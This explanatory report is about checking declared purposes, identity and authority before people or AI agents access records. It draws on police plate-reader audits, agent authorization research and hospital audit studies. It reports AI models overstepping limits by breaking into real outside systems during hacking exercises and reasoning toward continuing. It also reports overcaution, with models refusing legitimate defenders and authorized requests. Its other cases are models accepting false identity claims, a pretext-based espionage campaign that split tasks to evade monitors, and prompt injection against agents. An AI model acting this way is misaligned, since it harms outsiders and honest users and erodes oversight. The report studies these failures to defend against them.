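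The case for Audit Assistance is stronger because it examines what officers do as well as what they enter. It looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of activity in the middle of the night. A sheriff in Bibb County, Georgia, credited it with uncovering misuse by three former deputies, according to Kantra. Savannah police fired six employees after an alert that Rankin and Lauer attribute to Flock's voluntary audit function. Authorities arrested five officers in Albany, Georgia, in a case that Flock publicized through WBOC's *Flock’s Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia*.

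These cases show that the tool can find misuse, but not what share of misuse it finds. Flock keeps the detection criteria secret, saying that publishing them would help people avoid detection. Isaacs therefore advised agencies not to replace human audits with the tool until there is evidence that it works.

The tool is also likely to work best against people who misuse their access many times. Many of the cases collected by the Institute for Justice involve hundreds or thousands of searches for the same few people, which no plausible investigation would explain. But the electricity company's employee who wants an ex-partner's new address needs to open the account only once, and one lookup recorded under a billing complaint wouldn't stand out.

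How well lockouts work depends on who reviews them. In some towns the administrator is the police chief, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that some chiefs have lost their jobs or faced charges over misuse of Flock. Security Management, a trade publication, wrote that many of the changes will work only if Flock's customers enforce them.

The offence menu matters more now that a city can let outside agencies search its cameras for some offences and not others, such as stolen cars but not immigration enforcement. The declaration can now limit access, which is an improvement, but a false entry can also open data that an honest one wouldn't. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) predicts that this filter will be fairly easy to bypass. Officers can select several offences, so the software should also allow a search only if the city permits all of them. Otherwise, an officer could get around a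 restriction by adding one permitted offence.

EFF argues that police should need a warrant to search a car's past movements. Unlike all of Flock's forms, a warrant requires a judge to assess the reason before the search. Getting a second person's approval for each of thousands of routine support tickets would be too slow, but the same idea works for a few sensitive actions.

### Turning a request into an enforced record

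On Flock, the officer enters an offence in one field and a plate in another, and nothing requires the two to match. A structured template for an agent can tie the declaration to the action. In the design from *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, a server turns the user's request into a record called an intent certificate and compares every later tool call with it.

The server starts from the authenticated user's message and ignores instructions in attachments, web pages or tool results. A classifier, which can use fixed rules, a language model or both, then fills in the certificate. The main fields are:

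- the permitted classes of action, such as read, create, delete or export;
- the permitted resources, such as particular records or a range of dates;
- limits on the effect, such as the number of items or the amount of money;
- the classifier's confidence;
- the strongest response the server may give, from refusing the call to executing it;
- an expiry time.

The certificate also contains the identities of the user and the software, and a hash of the request (a short code computed from its text). This prevents anyone from reusing the certificate for a different request or account.

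The server enforces the certificate twice. First it removes tools that the request doesn't justify, so an agent summarizing records never sees the export tool. Then it checks the details of each call. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50 dated yesterday, the server refuses an entry of 2,350 or one with another date, even though the agent chose the right tool.

A request with several stages gets several certificates. Suppose a user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete the one the user approves. The first certificate allows only reading. After the user chooses a record, the server issues a second certificate that allows the agent to delete only that record. The user doesn't need to know the record's number at the start, and the agent never has general permission to delete.

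The server's next step also depends on the classifier's confidence. If confidence is low, the server asks the user a question. If confidence is medium, the server prepares a draft for someone to review. It executes an action immediately only when confidence is high and the risk is low.

Filling in the certificate was the hard part. In tests on 55 requests, three open-weight models identified the right class of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the right limits on resources only 18% to 58% of the time. The model that was best at the limits also marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate approval, so the server has to be able to overrule the classifier.

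The researchers then ran the whole system on 198 trials in which the request was ambiguous or an attacker was trying to go beyond it. The server accepted 40 drafts (20%) that exceeded the request, but executed nothing unsafe. Of the 40 drafts, 24 had inflated amounts that the certificate should have ruled out. The other 16 resulted from a deceptive tool and passed as the creation of a record.

The system had no unsafe executions, but this is only limited reassurance because it also completed none of its 108 legitimate trials. In 36 of them it produced a draft for review, and in 67 the agent's call was malformed. The researchers also rescored the trials with much stricter limits. Under those limits, the server would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts, but legitimate drafts would have fallen from 36 to 15.

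The three models were much weaker than today's best, so a current model would probably fill in the limits more accurately and make fewer malformed calls. Still, a designer doesn't need a model to extract a value that the company already has.

### Policies that a model writes for each task

A fixed template works best when tasks resemble each other, but a personal assistant might have to back up photos in the morning and answer urgent messages in the afternoon. A more flexible approach is to have a language model write the rules for each task and ordinary software enforce them. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) describe Conseca, a system of this kind that they built at Google for an agent that works with files and email.

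Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request, the tool documentation and information that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names. It doesn't read the emails or files themselves, which might contain injected instructions. For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what a call's arguments must look like, and a short explanation for people. A program then checks each call against these rules, so an injected instruction can't make the program allow an exception.

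Tsai and Bagdasarian tested an agent on 20 tasks, five times each. It completed an average of 14.0 tasks without any policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under one that banned all changes. To test security, they planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out any requests in its urgent emails. This illustrates well why the same action needs different rules for different tasks, but a single planted email is a limited test of security.

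*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in Conseca's design. Its guarantees hold only if the model that writes the policy is safe. Because Conseca judges each action separately, a hijacked agent could also combine several harmless-looking actions to produce a harmful result. Banning dangerous combinations, as Muruaga's gateway does, would help with the second weakness but not the first.

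Because Conseca fixes its rules at the start, it also works poorly when the user's request refers to instructions elsewhere. If a user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the model has to write the policy without seeing those tasks. Progent, the system from Shi and colleagues, updates its policy as the agent works. Suppose the agent has to follow a to-do list in an email, which includes summarizing the user's recent messages and posting the summary on Slack. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Once the agent has read it, the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. This change needs approval because it expands the agent's access. When the agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model restricts posts to that name, and this change takes effect automatically.

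If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the program blocks the email because no rule permits sending one. Progent makes such policy expansions less likely by first asking the model whether the policy might need to change, without showing it the tool's output.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy alone, without any updates, reduced it to 2.5%. In the main test, an automatic approver simulated a careless user by accepting every expansion of the policy, so the low rate doesn't depend on careful approvals. But Progent assumes that the user's request is benign, and Conseca also trusts the user, so neither system would catch a pretext.

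### When the model misreads the request

If a model writes a policy that is too narrow, the agent can't do its work, and someone will probably notice. A policy that is too broad lets the task succeed, and the extra access may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. A company that judges the model by completed tasks will therefore miss the overly broad policies, which are the more dangerous mistakes.

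An example policy from Tsai and Bagdasarian has both faults. The user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy allows a reply only if its subject contains the word "urgent", which would block a reply to a message headed "Server down". According to the explanation, the recipient must be on the list of work users, but the rule accepts any address at the company's domain. Someone who approved the policy after reading only the explanation would allow more recipients than they realized.

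Conseca can have the user approve a policy before the agent starts. This is worth doing for unusual or risky tasks, but the approver should see what the rules allow in practice, preferably with a few examples of accepted and refused calls. Asking for approval would make little sense for routine tickets, because people soon approve such requests out of habit.

Progent's solver doesn't protect against a mistaken first policy. If that policy is too broad, later ones can be just as broad without needing approval. Shi and colleagues suggest having a person review the first policy, or having the company write general rules that take priority over anything the model produces. For the electricity company, one such rule could be that no policy may allow a credit above £150. That limit would apply even if the model misread a question about a bill as a request for a large refund.

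It also matters who fills in each field. The agent shouldn't write its own template, since it might have read injected instructions or make the scope wider for convenience. The declarer knows the purpose best but also has a reason to misstate it. For ticket 4471, software should copy the account number from the ticket, and a company-approved table should supply the permitted actions and the credit limit for billing complaints. A model can then suggest further restrictions based on what the customer wrote. If it misreads the complaint, it may block something necessary, but it can't grant access to another account.

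### Which form suits which work

Typed records suit repetitive, sensitive work, such as reading customer accounts, hospital files or licence-plate histories. These tasks usually have an identifiable object, and most involve the same few actions, so one template can serve thousands of sessions. Designing a template is hard to justify for a task that comes up once a year.

A menu works well as the first field of a typed record, where each entry selects a set of permissions. "Billing complaint" could allow the agent to read bills and issue a small credit, while "change of address" would allow neither. A menu alone is adequate for statistics or low-risk work, but it adds little security if every entry grants the same access.

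Free text is better for varied work, such as programming, where a menu would be too long or too general. A model can turn the request into a policy, as in Progent, and mistakes are tolerable if the agent works on copies or people can undo its changes. Free text can also accompany a typed record to explain it to reviewers. The software shouldn't grant access based on that explanation, because the declarer could then use it to bypass the stricter fields.

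Menus also need a way to handle tasks that nobody anticipated. Without an "Other" entry, an honest employee with an unusual task has to choose a false reason. But if "Other" gives the same access as a normal entry, it becomes the easiest way to avoid stating a purpose. Flock sensibly requires a written reason with "Other", but users can still enter meaningless text such as "hehehe".

The intent-certificate design has a better rule for unclear requests. It classifies them as "unknown" and limits the agent to using minimal tools, asking the user a question or preparing a draft. The electricity company could similarly block access to customer accounts when the declared task is "Other", until a person has read the explanation and filled in a typed record for that session.

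Reviews of "Other" tickets have to be quick, or employees will learn to pick the nearest wrong entry instead. If 3% of 1,000 daily tickets use "Other" and each takes two minutes to review, the work takes one hour a day. When the same explanation keeps appearing, the company should add an entry for it. If the use of "Other" suddenly drops to almost zero after reviews begin, the company should check a sample of tickets filed under the other entries, because the unusual tasks have probably moved there.

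## Checking who is declaring and whether the claim is true

An employee who wants an ex-partner's new address can fill in every field of a typed record. The account number exists, the actions are the usual ones for a billing complaint, and the session expires after four hours. But no customer has complained, and the company can find that out only from evidence outside the declaration.

### Identity, authority and facts

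A specific declaration can be false about who is making it, about that person's right to set the task, or about the facts behind the task. Each needs different evidence:

| Question | What can answer it | What a conversation can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking? | A login with a security key, or a code sent to the phone number on file | That a caller who knows the last bill's amount is the account holder |
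| May this person authorize the task? | The company's list of people who may act on the account; for a security test, consent from the system's owner | That a landlord may see a tenant's bill |
| Are the stated facts true? | Evidence the declarer doesn't control, such as a ticket or a test of the network | That a customer complained, or that a system is only a simulation |

Answering one question does little to answer the others. The dishonest employee really is an employee, and support staff may open any account, so the employee passes the identity and authority checks while lying about the complaint.

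A monitor that reads only the declaration can't solve this by being more intelligent. If an honest person and a liar submit the same text d, then

P(approve | d is true) = P(approve | d is false)

because the monitor receives the same input in both cases. A good model may notice contradictions, which catches careless liars, but it can't separate two identical declarations. Waiting to see what the agent does isn't enough either, since conduct can disprove a stated purpose but can't confirm one.

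### Models that run their own identity test

A model can correctly reject an identity claim and then accept it a few messages later without any real evidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) had a user tell each of five models that he or she was one of its developers. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to write questions to test the claim, and gave technically detailed answers drawing on public information.

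Claude refused to test the user's identity because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked questions but said the answers could show only what the user knew, not who they were. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 said the user was verified. Llama 3.2 also accepted the claim, then said it could see details of its own deployment, some of which didn't match the computer it was running on. The study reports only one outcome per model, so another run might turn out differently.

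The models that accepted the claim had written the questions, decided what a convincing answer would contain and graded the replies. A stranger can get answers from a document, a colleague or another model, so harder questions wouldn't have fixed the problem. The electricity company would make the same mistake if it identified callers by asking the amount of their last bill, which an ex-partner may well know.

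The models accepted the false identity, but this didn't visibly give the user any extra access. The evidence for Qwen and Mistral is weak because the researchers only asked whether the user's new status had any effect on access, and both models answered no. They tested Llama more directly by asking for secrets such as access keys, which it still refused to give.

The greater danger is that other software copies the model's verdict into a summary or memory and later treats it as fact. Abbas and Xu recommend storing each role with its issuer, the strength of the check and an expiry time, in fields that generated text can't create or upgrade. There is good reason to store claims of authorization the same way. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that ordinary summaries and memory notes often dropped the warning that a claim was unverified. Without the warning, three monitors running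 on small models approved 57% to 81% of risky actions, compared with at most 5% when it was intact.

### When the right answer depends on real authority

Reliable information about identity and authority helps only if the model uses it properly. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do so with 135 pairs of scenarios in a fictional consulting firm. The two scenarios in a pair contain the same request but differ in one field set by the software, so the agent should act in one and refuse in the other. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to send a client's contact list to a colleague. The software labels the memo's author as a verified colleague in one scenario and an unverified outsider in the other. In other pairs, the field that differs is the list of actions the session permits.

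A model passes a pair only by getting both halves right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. These are the averages for ten models, which the researchers tested in April and May 2026:

| What the software provides | Authorized requests completed | Unauthorized requests refused | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither label nor permissions | 61% | 40% | 6% |
| Label showing who wrote each text | 63% | 54% | 20% |
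| List of permitted actions | 61% | 83% | 46% |
| Both | 63% | 86% | 49% |
| Both, and it blocks unauthorized calls | 63% | 100% | 63% |

In the top row, the two halves of each pair look identical to the model, so it passes a pair only when its answers happen to differ in the right direction. Some real agents work in roughly this way. Siu and colleagues inspected four related open-source programs that connect agents to chat channels and tools. None gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user may do.

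The extra information more than doubled refusals of unauthorized requests but barely affected how often models completed authorized ones. Software that blocks every unauthorized call can't raise that completion rate, because it can't make the agent attempt an action. In a review of 500 failures on authorized requests, 22% were refusals that cited the resource's sensitivity, and 12% included a claim that an authorization was missing when the software had reported no such thing. The test's five-turn limit accounts for some of the rest. Excluding runs that ended at the limit raises completion with both kinds of information from 63% to 67%.

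The averages don't show that models failed in opposite ways. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones. Four other models refused nearly all unauthorized requests but completed only between 33% and 61% of authorized ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 64% of pairs right. All ten models predate the current generation, which may do better, but a company doesn't have to wait for a model that always reads permission lists correctly. Ordinary software can look up whether a landlord may act on a tenant's account before the agent sees the request.

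Software has a harder time establishing which text caused an action. When the researchers placed forged labels or permissions inside documents, models followed them in 25 of 300 runs, despite instructions to trust only the labels added by the software. Six of the ten models never followed one. The benchmark assumes that the genuine labels are correct and that a verified colleague is allowed to give the agent work, so it tests identity and authority, but not whether a colleague with the right permissions is telling the truth.

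### How stated authorization affects honest users

Liars can copy a statement such as "I'm authorized to do this", and making it can also hurt honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students had sent to AI models during a US competition in which they defended live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from legitimate defenders, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization or the competition and 11.6% of those that didn't.

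The students who mentioned their authorization may have been refused more often because they were asking for more sensitive help. To test this, the researchers rewrote requests to remove the mention, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the mention itself raised the rate, but the evidence is weak. The paper's percentages imply that only about 130 requests mentioned authorization, so the drop amounts to roughly ten requests. The paper also describes rewriting the requests that models had refused, and some of those might have succeeded on a second attempt without any change.

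Models refused 50% of requests that combined authorization with attack vocabulary, such as "exploit". This is the most striking figure, but it has even weaker support, because the published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests. The automatic refusal detector also overcounted, classing 50% of a sample of 200 responses as refusals when human reviewers counted 35%. The three models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

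Even so, the study is useful to compare with Hu's, because an unsupported claim of authorization made models more likely to act in one and apparently less likely in the other. Neither reaction depends on whether the claim is true. If a company tunes its monitor to reject more of these claims, it will turn away more honest people as well as more liars, and if it tunes the monitor to accept more, it will let more of both through. To tell them apart, the company needs evidence that honest people can supply and liars usually can't.

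### An espionage campaign presented as security testing

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main escalations.

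The operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presented the attacks as defensive testing. This pretext misrepresented their identity, their authority and the facts. It was plausible because real security testers do much the same things to a system as intruders do, except that testers have the owner's consent. Nothing in the conversation could establish that consent, but a call to almost any of the targets could have exposed the lie.

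The operators also split the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, so a monitor judging single steps would have seen little wrong. The sustained scale of the activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, spent ten days mapping the operation and notified the affected organizations. By then the pretext had worked long enough for the group to get into several networks.

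Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted this method of running operations.

### Models told that real systems were a simulation

A declaration can also be false without anyone lying. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises.

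Anthropic was the genuine declarer, and it had every right to set an exercise. It was wrong about the network, and it couldn't authorize an attack on outsiders whatever it believed. The prompts also didn't say which systems were in scope. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed, and it included this one in a fuller assessment in September:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. In one of them it deleted a user's account.
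- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated systems near its target and stopped after it recognized a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried repeatedly to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. It then broke into an outside system.

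In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. This change seems justified. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the outputs from its run one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The false declaration caused the initial mistake, and the model then kept using it to justify continuing.

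Opus 4.7 did recognize that its target was real, but its reasoning assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with different evidence. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in 67% when a registration record showed that the business was years old. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, almost all of it read-only, and an explicit prohibition from the operator stopped it completely. Evidence that it lacked permission therefore affected this model far more than evidence that the company was real. A declaration should state which systems are in scope so that the agent doesn't have to infer this from a description of the setting.

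Software outside the model should enforce the scope, because writing it down still isn't enough. With Mythos 5, a reminder to touch only the named systems stopped the harmful activity in 90% of replays when it was the most recent message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Anthropic could have checked the central fact before the exercises began by testing every route from the machines to the internet. An electricity company faces a smaller version of this problem when a developer tells an agent that it is working on a test database. The company can issue test credentials that don't work on live customer records, so an honest mistake causes an error message instead of a data breach.

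Anthropic found that auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. This supports the decision to withhold an agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

### Vetting security users in advance

AI companies have begun to settle some questions about identity and authority before a conversation starts. They do this partly to help honest cyber defenders, who still faced high refusal rates in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

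OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers of Daybreak, the company's security access programme. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, while Daybreak Red adds more advanced and offensive tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, considers their intended use, monitors what they do and requires legal attestations. Its overview of the programme limits members to systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

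Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Organizations describe their security work, let Anthropic verify who they are, and attest to security controls that become stricter with each tier. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. Approval covers an organization's own code and systems. A firm that wants to use the model on its customers' systems must apply separately for each service and name a company officer who signs off on it.

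Both programmes rely on a status granted through approval instead of an unverifiable claim typed into a conversation. The operators of the 2025 campaign would have needed a convincing organization as well as a convincing story. But approval covers a person or organization and a kind of work. It doesn't establish that the owner of a particular system has agreed to a particular test, even when the applicant has promised that every owner will agree.

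A provider could ask for proof with each new target, for example by issuing a code that the owner must publish on the target's website before the agent starts. An intruder who already controlled the site could publish the code too, so for the most dangerous work the provider should also contact the owner at an address it found independently.

### Approval by a second person

For a few sensitive actions, a company can ask a second person to confirm the declaration. This helps only if that person learns something the declarer didn't supply. A supervisor who sees "billing complaint, account 20417, please approve" has the same text as the monitor and will probably approve it. The supervisor can find out whether there is a complaint by phoning the customer on the number already on file.

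The company should choose the approver, because an employee with a pretext would choose a friend. The approver also shouldn't have a target for how many requests to clear. Suppose 20 of 1,000 daily tickets involve disclosing an address or changing where refunds go. At six minutes each, checking those 20 takes two hours, while checking all 1,000 would take 100 hours.

A false declaration is riskier to attempt when a second person must approve it, and the record then shows two names. The two people can still collude, or the approver may trust a colleague too readily.

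### What a signature proves

A digital signature protects a declaration after someone has made it. The declarer's device holds a private key, which it uses to compute a signature s from the exact text d. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that

Verify(public key, d, s) = true

If an agent, a summarizer or an attacker changes the account number in d, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed this text and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the text is true, or that the signer had the right to set the task.

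Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies this idea to shopping. Its signed declarations are called mandates. An intent mandate records what a user wants an agent to buy and within what limits, so that the agent can act while the user is away. A cart mandate records the user's approval of particular items at a particular price. If there is a dispute, the parties can compare the purchase with what the user signed.

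Signatures suit payments particularly well because people may usually spend their own money without giving a reason. Once the shop knows that the right person approved the purchase, it doesn't need to know why they want the shoes. But access to someone else's records is legitimate only for certain reasons. The employee could validly sign the invented billing complaint, and the signature wouldn't show whether the complaint was real.

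Signing the declaration would still be useful, because the employee couldn't later deny making it or claim that the agent had misread it. If the signed text includes the ticket number, the permitted actions and an expiry time, nobody can reuse it for another account. The system that checks customers' identities could also sign its results, which would prevent "unverified" from becoming "verified" in a summary.

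A signature or login is also only as reliable as its owner's control of the key. In one case Anthropic reported in September 2026, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Every request carried the company's valid credential. Keys that expire quickly, or that can't leave a physical device, reduce this risk. Anthropic is moving members of its verification programme away from long-lived keys, and in the meantime keys for members with Defense Access expire every seven days.

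### Small organizations, privacy and vetted users who misuse access

Verification is easiest for organizations that already have a security department, a legal team and a reputation. Individuals can apply only for Anthropic's lowest tier, and they need a paid plan. OpenAI first released the full hacking abilities of its Astra model to a small group that included the US government and organizations protecting critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). A small electricity supplier may wait longer for access, though it faces many of the same attackers.

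The process can be quick for people with the right background. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved by the company within three hours. It suggests that the approval depended on public work tied to a specific organization, such as published research or conference talks. Such work is sensible evidence of identity, but requiring it favours people whose employers let them publish. A competent administrator at a small utility may have no public work to cite.

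Managed services are a partial solution. An approved security firm can use the model on a small company's systems and deliver a report or corrected code, so the company doesn't need its own approval. But the company has to pay the firm and trust it with its systems.

Vetting can also reduce privacy. Anthropic requires data retention by default so that it can look for misuse, but the record of a security test may list a client's unfixed weaknesses. Some organizations are already exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Small customers are probably the least likely to qualify. The electricity company can limit the harm more simply by storing the result, method and time of each caller's check and discarding any copy of an identity document.

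Vetted people may still abuse their access, as police officers did with Flock's cameras. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its requirements won't prevent all misuse. If 20 in every 10,000 applicants have bad intentions and vetting stops nine out of ten of them, two will still get in, with fewer restrictions than unvetted users. A good record doesn't rule out bad intentions either. One extortionist in Anthropic's September report claimed that two of the companies they were extorting had paid them genuine rewards for reporting security flaws.

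Approval should therefore allow specific kinds of work and leave other limits in place. OpenAI still prohibits vetted members from stealing data, deploying malware or testing systems without permission, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Similarly, the electricity company can let an employee with ten years of good service handle sensitive tickets, but it should still require a ticket before that employee opens an account.

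## Cross-checking the declared task against the organization's records

A record cross-check compares the declared task with records that the declarer doesn't control, such as tickets, duty rosters or case files. Requiring a ticket number protects customers only if software looks the ticket up, because an employee can invent a number as easily as a police officer using Flock could.

### Six checks on ticket 4471

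Suppose an employee starts a session for the support agent and declares the task "resolve the billing complaint in ticket 4471". Before the agent opens an account, ordinary software can run six checks:

| Check | Where the answer comes from | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ticket exist? | Ticket database | An invented number |
| Is it open? | Ticket status | Reuse of a settled complaint |
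| Is this declarer handling it? | Assignment record | A number taken from a colleague's queue |
| Does it concern this customer? | Account number on the ticket | A real ticket cited to open a different account |
| Does it call for this action? | Ticket category and the company's table of permitted actions | A change of refund details under a billing complaint |
| Did someone else create it? | Login of the person who opened it | A ticket opened to justify the access |

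The session should start only if the ticket passes all six checks. Suppose the employee who wants an ex-partner's address cites ticket 4471, which is a stranger's complaint. The ticket exists and is open, so a system that checked only those two facts would start the session. But the assignment record lists a colleague as the handler, so the software blocks the session. If the employee instead cites a ticket from their own queue, it passes the assignment check but fails the next one, because its account number isn't the ex-partner's.

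The software has to fetch these facts directly from the ticketing system. If it accepts the agent's summary of the ticket, the agent or an injected instruction can supply facts that pass the checks. The software should also repeat the status, customer and action checks before each tool call, because a session can start on the right account and then move to another, or continue after the ticket closes.

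Five of the checks are simple comparisons. The action check sometimes needs judgment, for example when a dispute over a final bill depends on the date the customer moved out. A company can handle most cases with its table of permitted actions and send the rest to a person.

The creator check needs an exception because support staff open tickets for customers who phone. The software could look for a call from the customer's number on file shortly before the ticket was opened. If 300 of the 1,000 daily tickets come by phone and the call log confirms 90% of them, staff would have to pass the other 30 to a colleague. One failed check may be a typing error, but the software should alert a supervisor if an employee tries several ticket numbers for the same account.

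An access tool with a ticket field may store the number without running any of these checks, as Flock apparently does with police case codes. A buyer can test this by entering a number that was never issued, a closed ticket, a colleague's ticket and a ticket about another customer. If the tool accepts all four, the field only helps auditors, who can compare the number with the ticketing system after the employee has already seen the account.

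### Finding the reason for an access in hospital records

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, tested whether a hospital's own database could supply the reason for opening a patient's file, so that staff wouldn't have to enter one. Their method looks for a chain of records that connects the patient with the employee. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, this explains why he opened her file. An appointment with Dr Mike doesn't explain it unless another record connects Dave with Mike. One of their rules, which they call explanation templates, can be written as follows:

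an access by employee u to patient p has an explanation if there is a doctor d such that Appointment(p, d) and SameGroup(d, u)

They applied such rules to a week of records from the University of Michigan Health System, in which about 12,000 employees made 4.5 million accesses to the files of 124,000 patients. They started with four simple explanations for an access: the employee had an appointment with the patient, had a visit with the patient, had written a document for the patient, or had opened the file before. These covered 90% of accesses.

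However, most of that 90% were repeat accesses. When Fabbri and LeFevre looked only at the first time an employee opened a patient's file, appointments, visits and documents explained just 11% of accesses. The repeat rule is also bad for security, and an electricity company shouldn't copy it, because one unjustified look at a file then explains every later look.

The 11% was low partly because hospitals book appointments with doctors, while nurses and others also need the file. No table recorded who worked with whom, so Fabbri and LeFevre inferred it from the access log. They scored the connection between employees u and v as

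W(u, v) = Σ 1/nₚ², over all patients p whose files both opened

where nₚ is the number of employees who opened patient p's file. Two people who share a patient that few others see therefore get a stronger connection than two who both opened a file that half the hospital has read. A clustering program then sorted the employees into groups. One clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included medical students who were training there that week, which a list of departments would have missed.

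With these groups and the simple explanations, the method explained over 94% of accesses on the last day of the week. Fabbri and LeFevre also added records of laboratory tests, medication and radiology. For first accesses on that day, the results depended on how long a chain of records they allowed:

| Connection between patient and employee | First accesses explained |
|---|---|
| Direct, such as an appointment with that doctor | 34% |
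| Typically through two kinds of record, such as an appointment and a prescription | 51% |
| Through a group of colleagues | 73% |

Longer chains also explain more accesses that have no real reason. To measure this, the researchers added fake accesses that paired employees with patients at random. With the original records and the broadest useful groups, the rules explained about one fake access for every 13 real ones. After they added the laboratory, medication and radiology records, the ratio rose to about one for every two. A company that accepts "a colleague of mine is handling this customer" as an explanation would face the same problem.

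Random pairs are also easier to detect than real snooping. Hospital employees tend to be curious about people they know, and if a nurse looked up a neighbour who was a patient on the nurse's ward, the records would contain a legitimate explanation. The method shows that such a reason existed, but the employee may have had a different one.

The remaining accesses weren't necessarily suspicious either. Many came from anaesthetists, nurses who help with drips throughout the hospital, and the health records and paging departments. The researchers' data didn't record which patients these employees were doing their work for. Even if the method explained 94% of accesses all week, about 270,000 would be left unexplained. An electricity company would probably have a similar problem with meter engineers and fraud investigators, whose work may not begin with a customer's ticket.

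### Later hospital work

Records can also show that people flagged by other rules were doing their jobs. Some hospitals automatically treat an access as high-risk when an employee opens the file of a relative or co-worker. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) examined such rules on eight million accesses from one week and found that five simple clinical reasons explained between 16% and 43% of the high-risk accesses. These figures are minimums, since other accesses may have had reasons the researchers didn't look for.

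Fabbri founded a company, Maize Analytics, based on the method. Its tool filters out 95% to 99% of accesses, according to the developer's own figure in a poster in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017). On a log the size of Michigan's, that would still leave 45,000 to 225,000 accesses a week, so the tool also ranks them by how suspicious they look.

Independent evidence is harder to find. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that researchers rarely use real audit logs to test methods for detecting unusual access.

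Most of this work examines accesses after they happen, because a hospital that blocks a doctor could harm a patient. Checking afterwards can still prevent repeated snooping. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports a nonrandomized hospital trial in which an email warning after the first unauthorized access was 95% effective in preventing another. But one look is enough to find an ex-partner's address, so the electricity company should check the ticket before granting access.

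### Exceptions in Norwegian hospitals

Norway's hospitals check their records before letting an employee open a patient's file. According to *Fact sheet 14*, guidance for the country's health sector, the employee's job isn't enough, and there must also be a decision to provide care to that patient. The widely used DIPS system searches for evidence of that decision, such as a referral, a planned appointment or a place on the operating list. If it finds none, the employee can still open the file by choosing a reason from a menu or, in an emergency, by typing one.

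Staff need these exceptions because care often doesn't follow the records. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on exceptions. It found that employees used them too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for them to count as exceptions. Auditing the logs wasn't feasible because they were too large and the stated reasons too uninformative.

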